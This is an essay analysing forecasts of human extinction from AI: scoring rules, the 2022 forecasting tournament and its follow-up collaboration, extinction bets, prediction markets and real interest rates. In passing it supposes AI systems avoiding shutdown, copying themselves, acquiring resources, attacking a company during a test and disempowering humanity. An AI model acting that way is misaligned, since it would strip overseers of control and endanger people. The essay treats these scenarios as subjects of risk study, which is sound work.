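The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for telling apart events that will and won't happen, as well as for calibration. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 80% on four days, including the three wet ones, and 10% on the other six. His calibration is slightly off, but he scores 0.082 because he can tell wet days from dry ones.

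It also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, she expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% and says so expects a score of 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.33.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

The incentive to be honest disappears when the event would kill everyone. Nobody would collect a score after extinction, so the first half of the formula drops out and leaves (1 − q)p², where q is the probability the forecaster believes and p is the one they report. This penalty is lowest when p is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks extinction is 60% likely would therefore score best by forecasting 0%.

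The scoring problem affects Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts and are scored for accuracy. In a 2023 comparison of published estimates, Rose Hadshar gave the site's figure as 1.9% for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 95% by 2100. Its figure for a reduction of more than 10% was 3.99%. Both figures are now old, and neither is strictly about extinction, since even a 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people alive. Forecasters on the site also had little to gain from giving a high number, because points would be worth nothing after such a disaster, though many probably answered honestly anyway.

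More recent Metaculus figures concern when transformative AI will arrive rather than extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the site's median forecast for transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, was 2032.

### What fifteen years of survival would show

If humanity is still here in 2041, a forecaster who gave a 60% chance of extinction by then will have a Brier score of 0.36 on the question, and one who gave 1% will have a score of 0.0001. This gap doesn't settle which forecaster was better, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 60% gets 0.36 four times in ten. A better test is to compare the probabilities they gave to survival, which were 40% and 99%.

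The 60% forecaster gave survival a 40% chance, and the 1% forecaster gave it 99%. By Bayes' rule, survival favours the 1% forecaster by a factor of 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the 1% forecaster about a 71% chance of being right. This calculation treats survival as ordinary evidence, although some philosophers doubt that survivors can learn anything from it.

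A factor of 2.5 won't change firm views much. Someone who was 90% sure that the 60% forecaster understood AI better would still be 78% sure after fifteen years without extinction. In an ordinary tournament, five independent questions with the same forecasts and the same result would favour the 1% forecaster by a factor of 93, but forecasters can be scored on only one such question about extinction.

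Survival separates moderate forecasts even less. If a forecaster who said 10% and one who said 1% started out equally credible, survival would shift the odds to about 52 to 48 in favor of the one who said 1%. It would count heavily only against people who were nearly certain of extinction. Someone who said 99% gave survival a 1% chance, so survival would shift the odds by a factor of 99 toward the forecaster who said 1%.

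Survival for part of the period may also be weaker evidence. If both forecasters expect a constant yearly risk, surviving the first five years moves even odds only to about 57 to 43. If the 60% forecaster instead expected all the danger to come from a crisis in those five years, the odds would reach 71 to 29 by the end of them, and surviving the next ten years would change the odds almost not at all. A forecaster who wants others to learn from her record therefore has to state when she expects the danger as well as how large it is.

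### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get careful forecasts despite these problems. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treated the results as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but stressed how much the two groups disagreed.

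Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

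The institute spent about six months writing definitions, including about three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Participants could win money for persuasive explanations. The institute also scored how well they predicted one another's forecasts for dates after 2030.

Hadshar reports the medians for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

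| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

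The median probability given to human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts in all fields and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. At one point in the interview, Karger mistakenly gives the 6% and 1% totals as the figures for AI.

A 60% probability of extinction by 2041 is about 55 times the AI experts' forecast for 2050 and 2,000 times the superforecasters', although both forecasts covered nine more years. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these are not their current views. Even so, a high near-term probability in 2022 would have been far above the typical forecast in either group.

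Both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100, so experts did not give higher numbers for every risk. Participants could base that forecast on a long historical record, whereas forecasts about AI had to rest on arguments about systems nobody had built. But people who gave AI a high probability also tended to give high probabilities to biological and nuclear disasters, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile civilisation is in general.

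The superforecasters' small numbers may not have been precise. Their medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and the 1% also covers other causes, but some people may have picked a number that felt small. In the institute's experiment, showing members of the public example odds greatly lowered their answers, but nobody tested how much this would have lowered the superforecasters'. Karger told 80,000 Hours that most research on forecasting methods used questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%.

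### What the participants disagreed about

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its economic effects. The median arrival date for an advanced AI system, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2–3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected that advanced AI would be built but that the world would be slow to adopt it.

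A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that somebody builds AGI by 2070, which separated their views on its timing from their views on its danger. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the experts, with neither group near 60%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so differing views on when AGI will arrive cannot explain the whole disagreement.

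Many superforecasters thought it would be very hard to kill almost everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Others answered that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of another project.

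This argument explains only part of the gap. The experts' forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their forecast for an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity was nearly six times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would cause such a disaster at all.

### Four months without persuasion

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups' views closer or at least show why they differed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for good arguments.

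If participants had treated each other's opinions as evidence, their forecasts should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, because no result would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits the worried participants' theory that AI will be safe until it is powerful enough to overpower humans. Anyone who holds that theory should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

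They also found that the most worried participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is harder to explain away, because the participants were wrong about existing opinions, which they could have learned from the discussion. It suggests they thought their view was more widely shared than it was.

Some of the failure may have come from the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants said the discussions took place in written threads among mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled spending about ninety minutes on a single pandemic question and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted video calls. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and quoted the full report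 as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism event, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts who stayed may have been more worried than experts in general.

People outside the tournament also found it hard to defer to the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, called it awkward that both groups were so far from his estimate. He then looked for reasons to doubt the results, starting with the incentives.

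### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

The institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters give their own probability and also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say. Those whose predictions come closest to the groups' actual forecasts get the best scores, which the organisers can calculate immediately.

The idea depends on each group trusting the other's judgment. Suppose you have to predict the median forecast of people you consider careful and well informed, and you cannot ask them. Your best guess is that they will get roughly the right answer, so you try to work it out yourself. If both groups reason like this, rewarding them for predicting each other's forecasts gives them a reason to look for the truth.

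The reasoning fails when someone thinks the other group is wrong. A participant might privately believe that AI has a 60% chance of causing extinction by 2100 but, having listened closely to everyone else, predict a median of 0.4% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. Her reciprocal score would be almost perfect, but it wouldn't measure whether her own 60% is right.

In the tournament, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of disaster. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Anyone who thinks reciprocal scores reveal good judgment therefore has a reason to lower a high forecast.

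Superforecasters' better reciprocal scores are a weak reason to trust their long-range forecasts over those of experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they would probably know one another's views whether or not those views are accurate. Good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that they correlate with accuracy over decades.

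### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in September 2025, describes the results.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each had assigned to the results AI achieved on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

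| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, while fifteen years of survival would favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 60% by a factor of only 2.5. Short-range questions can distinguish between forecasters much faster than the extinction question can, but these questions, like Kokotajlo's successful predictions, were about the pace of AI rather than its danger.

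The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting technology to move fast would have produced both the experts' better forecasts on AI and their worse ones on climate technology.

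Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

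The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so the more accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

The tournament's results undermine a popular argument for dismissing high forecasts, that superforecasters have a proven record and give low numbers. That record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and on this tournament's questions the superforecasters had no advantage over experts. They were further off than the experts on AI, the subject that matters most here. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that two forecasting groups with excellent results elsewhere, Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. Two examples noticed by a worried reader prove little, but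 they show that forecasters with good records don't always give low probabilities.

There is also little support for the opposite argument, that we should trust the worried forecasters because they saw AI progress coming. Experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of only 25%, and tournament participants who did well on short-range questions did not tend to be more worried than the others.

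The check shows that these records give a reader no reason to prefer one group over the other, but it doesn't establish that their extinction forecasts are equally good. There were only 38 questions, and many concerned unlikely events or slow trends that almost anybody could get right, so differences in skill may not have had much chance to appear.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast, made only about a year ahead, was about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, it was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some respondents had not extended existing trends. Extending trends would have worked well for the 2022 participants too, but it offers little help with extinction, because there are no past human extinctions to form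 a trend.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters working together

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group had eleven experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical worried participant spent 31.

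The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI would not count.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

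Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not seem to explain the deadlock. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the worried group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed sharply about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group gave a median of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450. Their forecasts of harm over a thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing caused by AI.

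The sceptics also considered AI dangerous. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But they thought killing everyone would remain difficult. Compared with the worried group, they also thought AI was less likely to develop goals leading to extinction and were more confident that society would respond.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large, less intelligent animals. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics regarded as a poor guide to the future. After eight weeks of discussion, neither side had a way to test which kind of reasoning works better.

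### Choosing early indicators

The collaboration also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so that both groups could learn something without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happened. For each candidate question, participants estimated the probability of catastrophe if the event in question happened and if it didn't.

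These numbers have to fit together. If E is the catastrophe and I is the indicator, then

P(E) = P(I) × P(E | I) + P(not I) × P(E | not I)

so today's forecast is the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. A person who expects future evidence to raise her estimate on average should raise it now.

The institute illustrates a useful indicator with someone in the worried group who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe. She gives the indicator a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is 25%, as it should be, and her estimate will move by about 7.5 percentage points on average. A sceptic who starts at 1% might have an indicator, also with a 20% chance, that would raise his estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't.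 At least half of each group had an indicator roughly this informative. The institute rated such indicators at 5–10% of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

A question can have little expected value even if one of its answers would be alarming. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1% if this happened. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Years without such a finding would reassure the worried group.

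The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for than to the theoretical arguments they distrusted. But it was not the event in the question, because attacking a company during a test doesn't establish that an AI can reproduce, support itself and resist shutdown.

An indicator can also change people's minds without bringing them closer together, because it may move both in the same direction or matter to only one of them. The institute therefore calculated how much of the gap each question would close on average. The METR question would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, and no question with a 2030 deadline did much better. The questions most useful to the worried group tended to concern alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technology and harmful attempts by AI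 to gain power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and progress on most AI abilities, which take up much of the public argument, mattered little to either group.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. If respected colleagues become more worried, that may be a sign of important new evidence. But if the members of a group all watch one another, they could also become more worried together without any new evidence.

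A person with a high near-term forecast can apply the same method to her own forecast. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of extinction by 2041 and an 80% chance that AI will be doing nearly all AI research by the end of 2030. She might put extinction at 68% if that happens and 28% if it doesn't, which is consistent with her overall forecast because 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.60. If people are still doing much of the research at the end of 2030, she has committed to cutting her forecast from 60% to 28%, eleven years before its deadline.

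She has to write down the three numbers and the exact test beforehand, because afterwards she could easily decide that the indicator had never mattered or that it had nearly happened. Her 68% would remain untested even if AI did take over the research on schedule. To test it, an indicator would have to concern what such systems try to do and whether people can stop them, as the METR question did.

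## Bets, prediction markets and interest rates

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a share pays $1 when a candidate wins an election and it trades at 30 cents, anyone who puts the candidate's chance above 30% can expect to profit by buying. These purchases push the price up, moving it towards a probability that reflects what many traders know. Neither this mechanism nor the Brier score works for extinction, because no one would be left to collect the payout or score the forecast.

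### Why a market cannot price extinction

Suppose an exchange sells two shares. The YES share pays $1 in 2041 if humanity is extinct by then, and the NO share pays $1 if it isn't. A trader gives extinction a probability of q. A dollar in 2041 is worth v to her if she is alive and nothing if she is dead. The shares are then worth:

YES: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0

NO: q × 0 + (1 − q) × v = (1 − q)v

The YES share is worthless because it pays only when nobody can spend the money. The NO share pays whenever the trader can spend it, so it is worth (1 − q)v, the same as a dollar in a safe account that she can withdraw in 2041. A trader who gives extinction a 1% probability and one who gives it 60% should therefore offer the same prices, nothing for YES and the full price of a 2041 dollar for NO, so q cannot be inferred from their trades.

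The long wait for payment distorts prices in the other direction. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in fifteen years costs 48 cents today. If the exchange pays no interest, even someone certain of survival loses by paying more than 48 cents for NO. If enthusiasts pushed YES up to 40 cents, leaving NO at 60, nobody would gain by correcting the prices. A trader might also buy YES hoping to sell it for more after frightening news, but then she is betting on how other traders will react.

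Some people still bet on extinction on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The market *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?* stood at 7% in about September 2024, according to a list of related questions beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Another version, which stood at 12%, cancels all bets in 2027, so nobody can profit by holding a yes or no share to the end. The ordinary version's price may be lower because it rewards people for betting on survival, but the gap is only five points and different people may have traded in the two markets. Both prices are best read as opinion polls of Manifold's users.

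Markets can price disasters smaller than extinction, such as an AI accident that kills a million people, because the winning bettors would still be alive to spend their money. Inferring a probability of extinction from those prices also requires an argument about how often large disasters escalate to extinction.

### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money before the deadline, and if humanity survives past it, she pays back more than she received.

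The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The world does not count as ended while any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would have to pay even if an AI had permanently disempowered the survivors.

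Doubling money in thirteen years takes a real return, meaning a return after inflation, of about 5.5% a year. Caplan, who finds the danger fanciful, called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. If he could have earned 2% elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129 by 2030, so a promise of $200 is the better deal if his chance of collecting is above 129/200, or about 65%. At that interest rate, the bet favours Caplan if he sees less than a 35% chance of being unable to collect, and it favours Yudkowsky if his own estimate of that chance is higher than 35%.

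The bet is weak evidence that Yudkowsky put the probability above 35%. He wrote in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his. He proposed the bet as a joking attempt to use Caplan's luck to save the world, and said it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

The same reasoning gives the most that a pessimist should agree to repay for each dollar she receives. If p is her probability of extinction within T years and r is the real interest rate, the limit is

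k = (1 + r)^T / (1 − p)

If there were no danger, a saver earning 2% a year for fifteen years would want $1.35 in 2041 for giving up a dollar now. A pessimist who thinks humanity has a 40% chance of surviving until then expects to repay a loan only if it does, so she can promise up to 1.35/0.4, or about 3.4 times the sum she receives. This is equivalent to borrowing at 8.4% a year. An optimist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% gains from any repayment above about 1.36 times the sum lent. Any repayment between 1.36 and 3.4 times the loan therefore leaves both better off by their own estimates.

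But she gains only if she spends the money. If she invests the dollar at 2% and is alive in 2041, she will have $1.35 and may owe $3.40.

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan (2026) reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by the same deadline as in the first bet. He said that he would now double his money in under four years instead of more than twelve, but that people who fear AI should still find the bet more attractive than in 2017 because AI has advanced so fast.

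But the shorter period makes the terms much harsher. The bet is worthwhile for Colbourn only if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 46%, which implies a risk of about 14% a year. Someone who sees a 60% chance of extinction within fifteen years, at a constant yearly risk, sees only about a 22% chance within four. If she had held that view in 2017, she should have taken Yudkowsky's side then, but she should refuse Colbourn's side in 2026.

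Colbourn had already accepted similar terms for a larger sum. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, an optimist who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million describes transferring €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe the optimist €20,000 plus inflation. The €10,000 thus goes toward trying to prevent extinction, which may be worth more to Colbourn than spending it on himself.

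### Why few people make these bets

Commenting on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay a mortgage if the world ended either. Financially, it hardly differs. A person willing to borrow from Caplan at 8.4% a year should first take every ordinary loan she can get at a lower real rate. Caplan has made this point against the pessimists, saying he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

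Ordinary lenders limit how far anyone can do this. They check income and property, and they usually want monthly payments from the start, so the borrower repays much of the money before she expects to die. To profit fully from her forecast, she needs a lender who will ask for no payment until 2041.

Such a lender has to trust the borrower a lot. If Caplan thought Yudkowsky had a 30% chance of not paying, his average return would fall from 5.5% a year to about 2.6%. Another commenter pointed out that the belief itself raises the risk of default, because a person convinced the world is ending has less reason to keep enough money to repay. Collateral would reassure the lender, but the borrower has to own something valuable that she can keep using in the meantime. Colbourn has said he would bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house if he lost, but he found it hard to arrange a guarantee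 that satisfied the other side.

Someone who puts extinction at 60% also has to plan for the 40% chance that she is alive in 2041, perhaps with children and close to retirement. If she borrowed $50,000 on the worst terms she should accept, she would then owe about $168,000 in today's money. That debt could harm her more than the extra spending helped her, so the limit of 3.4 times applies only to sums that are small compared with her wealth. The bet is similarly lopsided for her reputation, which can only suffer, because nobody would be alive to see her win.

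People bet far more on AI when the winners can collect. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. If we ignore the time value of money, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. But it collects nothing if AI kills everyone before the economy has grown that much, so the bet leaves out that possibility.

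### The argument from interest rates

Saving and borrowing are small bets about the future, and far more people make them than are willing to bet with Caplan. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that interest rates should therefore reflect whether people expect AI to transform the world. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

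People save less if they expect to be dead, because they will not be there to use the savings. They also save less if they expect to be much richer, because a dollar matters more to them now than it will then. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate rises. The simplest version is an equation economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

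A yearly extinction risk of 6% raises ρ from 1% to about 7%, and the real interest rate from 3% to about 9%. If the interest rate started at 2%, it would rise to roughly 8.4%, which is also the highest rate the pessimist should pay Caplan, because the calculation is the same.

Some direct evidence supports the growth half of the argument. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave a similar result. All this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, far below 30% a year.

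No society has lived through a measured change in its risk of extinction, so Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence of how that risk affects saving and investment. They relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies make it plausible that people who expect to die young invest less in the future. They don't show that people respond in the same way to an argument about AI, which is far less certain than a genetic test.

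The theory also predicts that lesser disasters affect interest rates differently from extinction. If people expect to survive a catastrophe but be poorer, they have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Fear of disempowerment could have this effect if people thought they would still need money afterwards. Someone who puts the combined probability of extinction and disempowerment at sixty percent might therefore expect little change in interest rates, because the two effects could offset each other, depending on how she divides the sixty percent between them.

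### Real yields in late 2026

The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. At the end of 2022 the ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that market prices decisively contradicted the view that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

Yields have since risen a good deal. In November 2025, the government sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.843% (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). A year later, the yield at auction was 2.903%, the highest for that term since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, market yields were 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty (*US-Anleihen*, 2026).

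The table compares the last two of these with the yields that would follow if all investors shared a given forecast of extinction. It assumes a real rate of 2% without extinction risk, a constant risk until the forecast's deadline and no risk after it.

| What all investors believe | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of extinction | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% within ten years | 3.1% | 2.4% |
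| 50% within ten years | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 60% within fifteen years | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Actual yields, 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% |

Investors as a whole clearly do not act on a forecast of a 60% chance of extinction within fifteen years. If they did, the ten-year yield would be about three times as high as it is, and nearly double its record of 4.41%, set in January 2000. But if investors acted on a forecast like Evan Hubinger's, of a little over 10% within a decade, the yield would rise by only about one percentage point. Ten-year yields have risen by about that much in a single year, and nobody knows to within a point what they would be without AI. Yields therefore cannot show whether investors put the probability of extinction at 10% or at zero.

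Other forces explain much of the rise. *US-Inflationsanleihen* points to high inflation and to traders' expectation that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise rates in December. The New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* adds the federal deficit, the war with Iran and more than $200 billion of bonds that large technology companies had sold by August to pay for data centres. According to Financial Express's *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*, strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth. The strategists did not list fear of extinction as a cause.

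Even the claim that AI has raised long-term rates is in doubt. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The paper uses four models to estimate from bond prices what real rates investors expected five to ten years ahead, and adds up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each major release of an AI model. The estimates should have risen if investors had taken these releases as signs of coming abundance or death, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

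News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. They caution that the period is short and that they may have chosen the wrong dates. Investors could also have learned about AI gradually, between releases. Still, the result does not support the idea that AI progress is frightening bond investors. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects higher productivity to raise it, while the views of the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, imply that AI will lower it.

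### Whose beliefs set the yield

Chow and colleagues argued that either markets are right and transformative AI is far off, or markets are wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. The second option works well for an investor who expects very fast growth, because she can bet that interest rates will rise and will be alive to collect if she is right.

An investor who foresees extinction can bet on rising interest rates, but she profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. People usually trust market prices because well-informed traders make money by correcting them, but in this case those traders mostly cannot. Buyers of YES shares on extinction in a prediction market have the same problem.

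Without that correction, yields depend mainly on the beliefs of the people who own most of the world's wealth. Chow and colleagues suggest treating asset prices roughly as a wealth-weighted average across investors. If people who expect a 6% yearly risk own 1% of the wealth, they add about 0.06 percentage points to interest rates, which is far too little to notice. Borrowing to spend would give them a little more influence at first, but it would use up their wealth, so their influence would shrink for as long as the world survived.

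A calm bond market should reassure a pessimist only to the extent that investors would have noticed a real danger. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction by 2041 at 60%, and thinks investors would stay calm 90% of the time if it were coming and 99% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the calm lowers her forecast only to 58%. If she instead thinks investors would stay calm half the time if extinction were coming, her forecast falls to 43%. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, because most investors have probably never tried to estimate the risk and would gain little from doing so.

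The market is a better test of when powerful AI will arrive. Most people who expect superintelligence soon also see a fair chance that it goes well, and many of them expect enormous growth if it does. Investors have good reason to anticipate that growth, which would push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for rates to rise. If AI takes over human work and its benefits go to those who already own wealth, people will compete to own more of it beforehand. In the paper's model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, far above actual rates.

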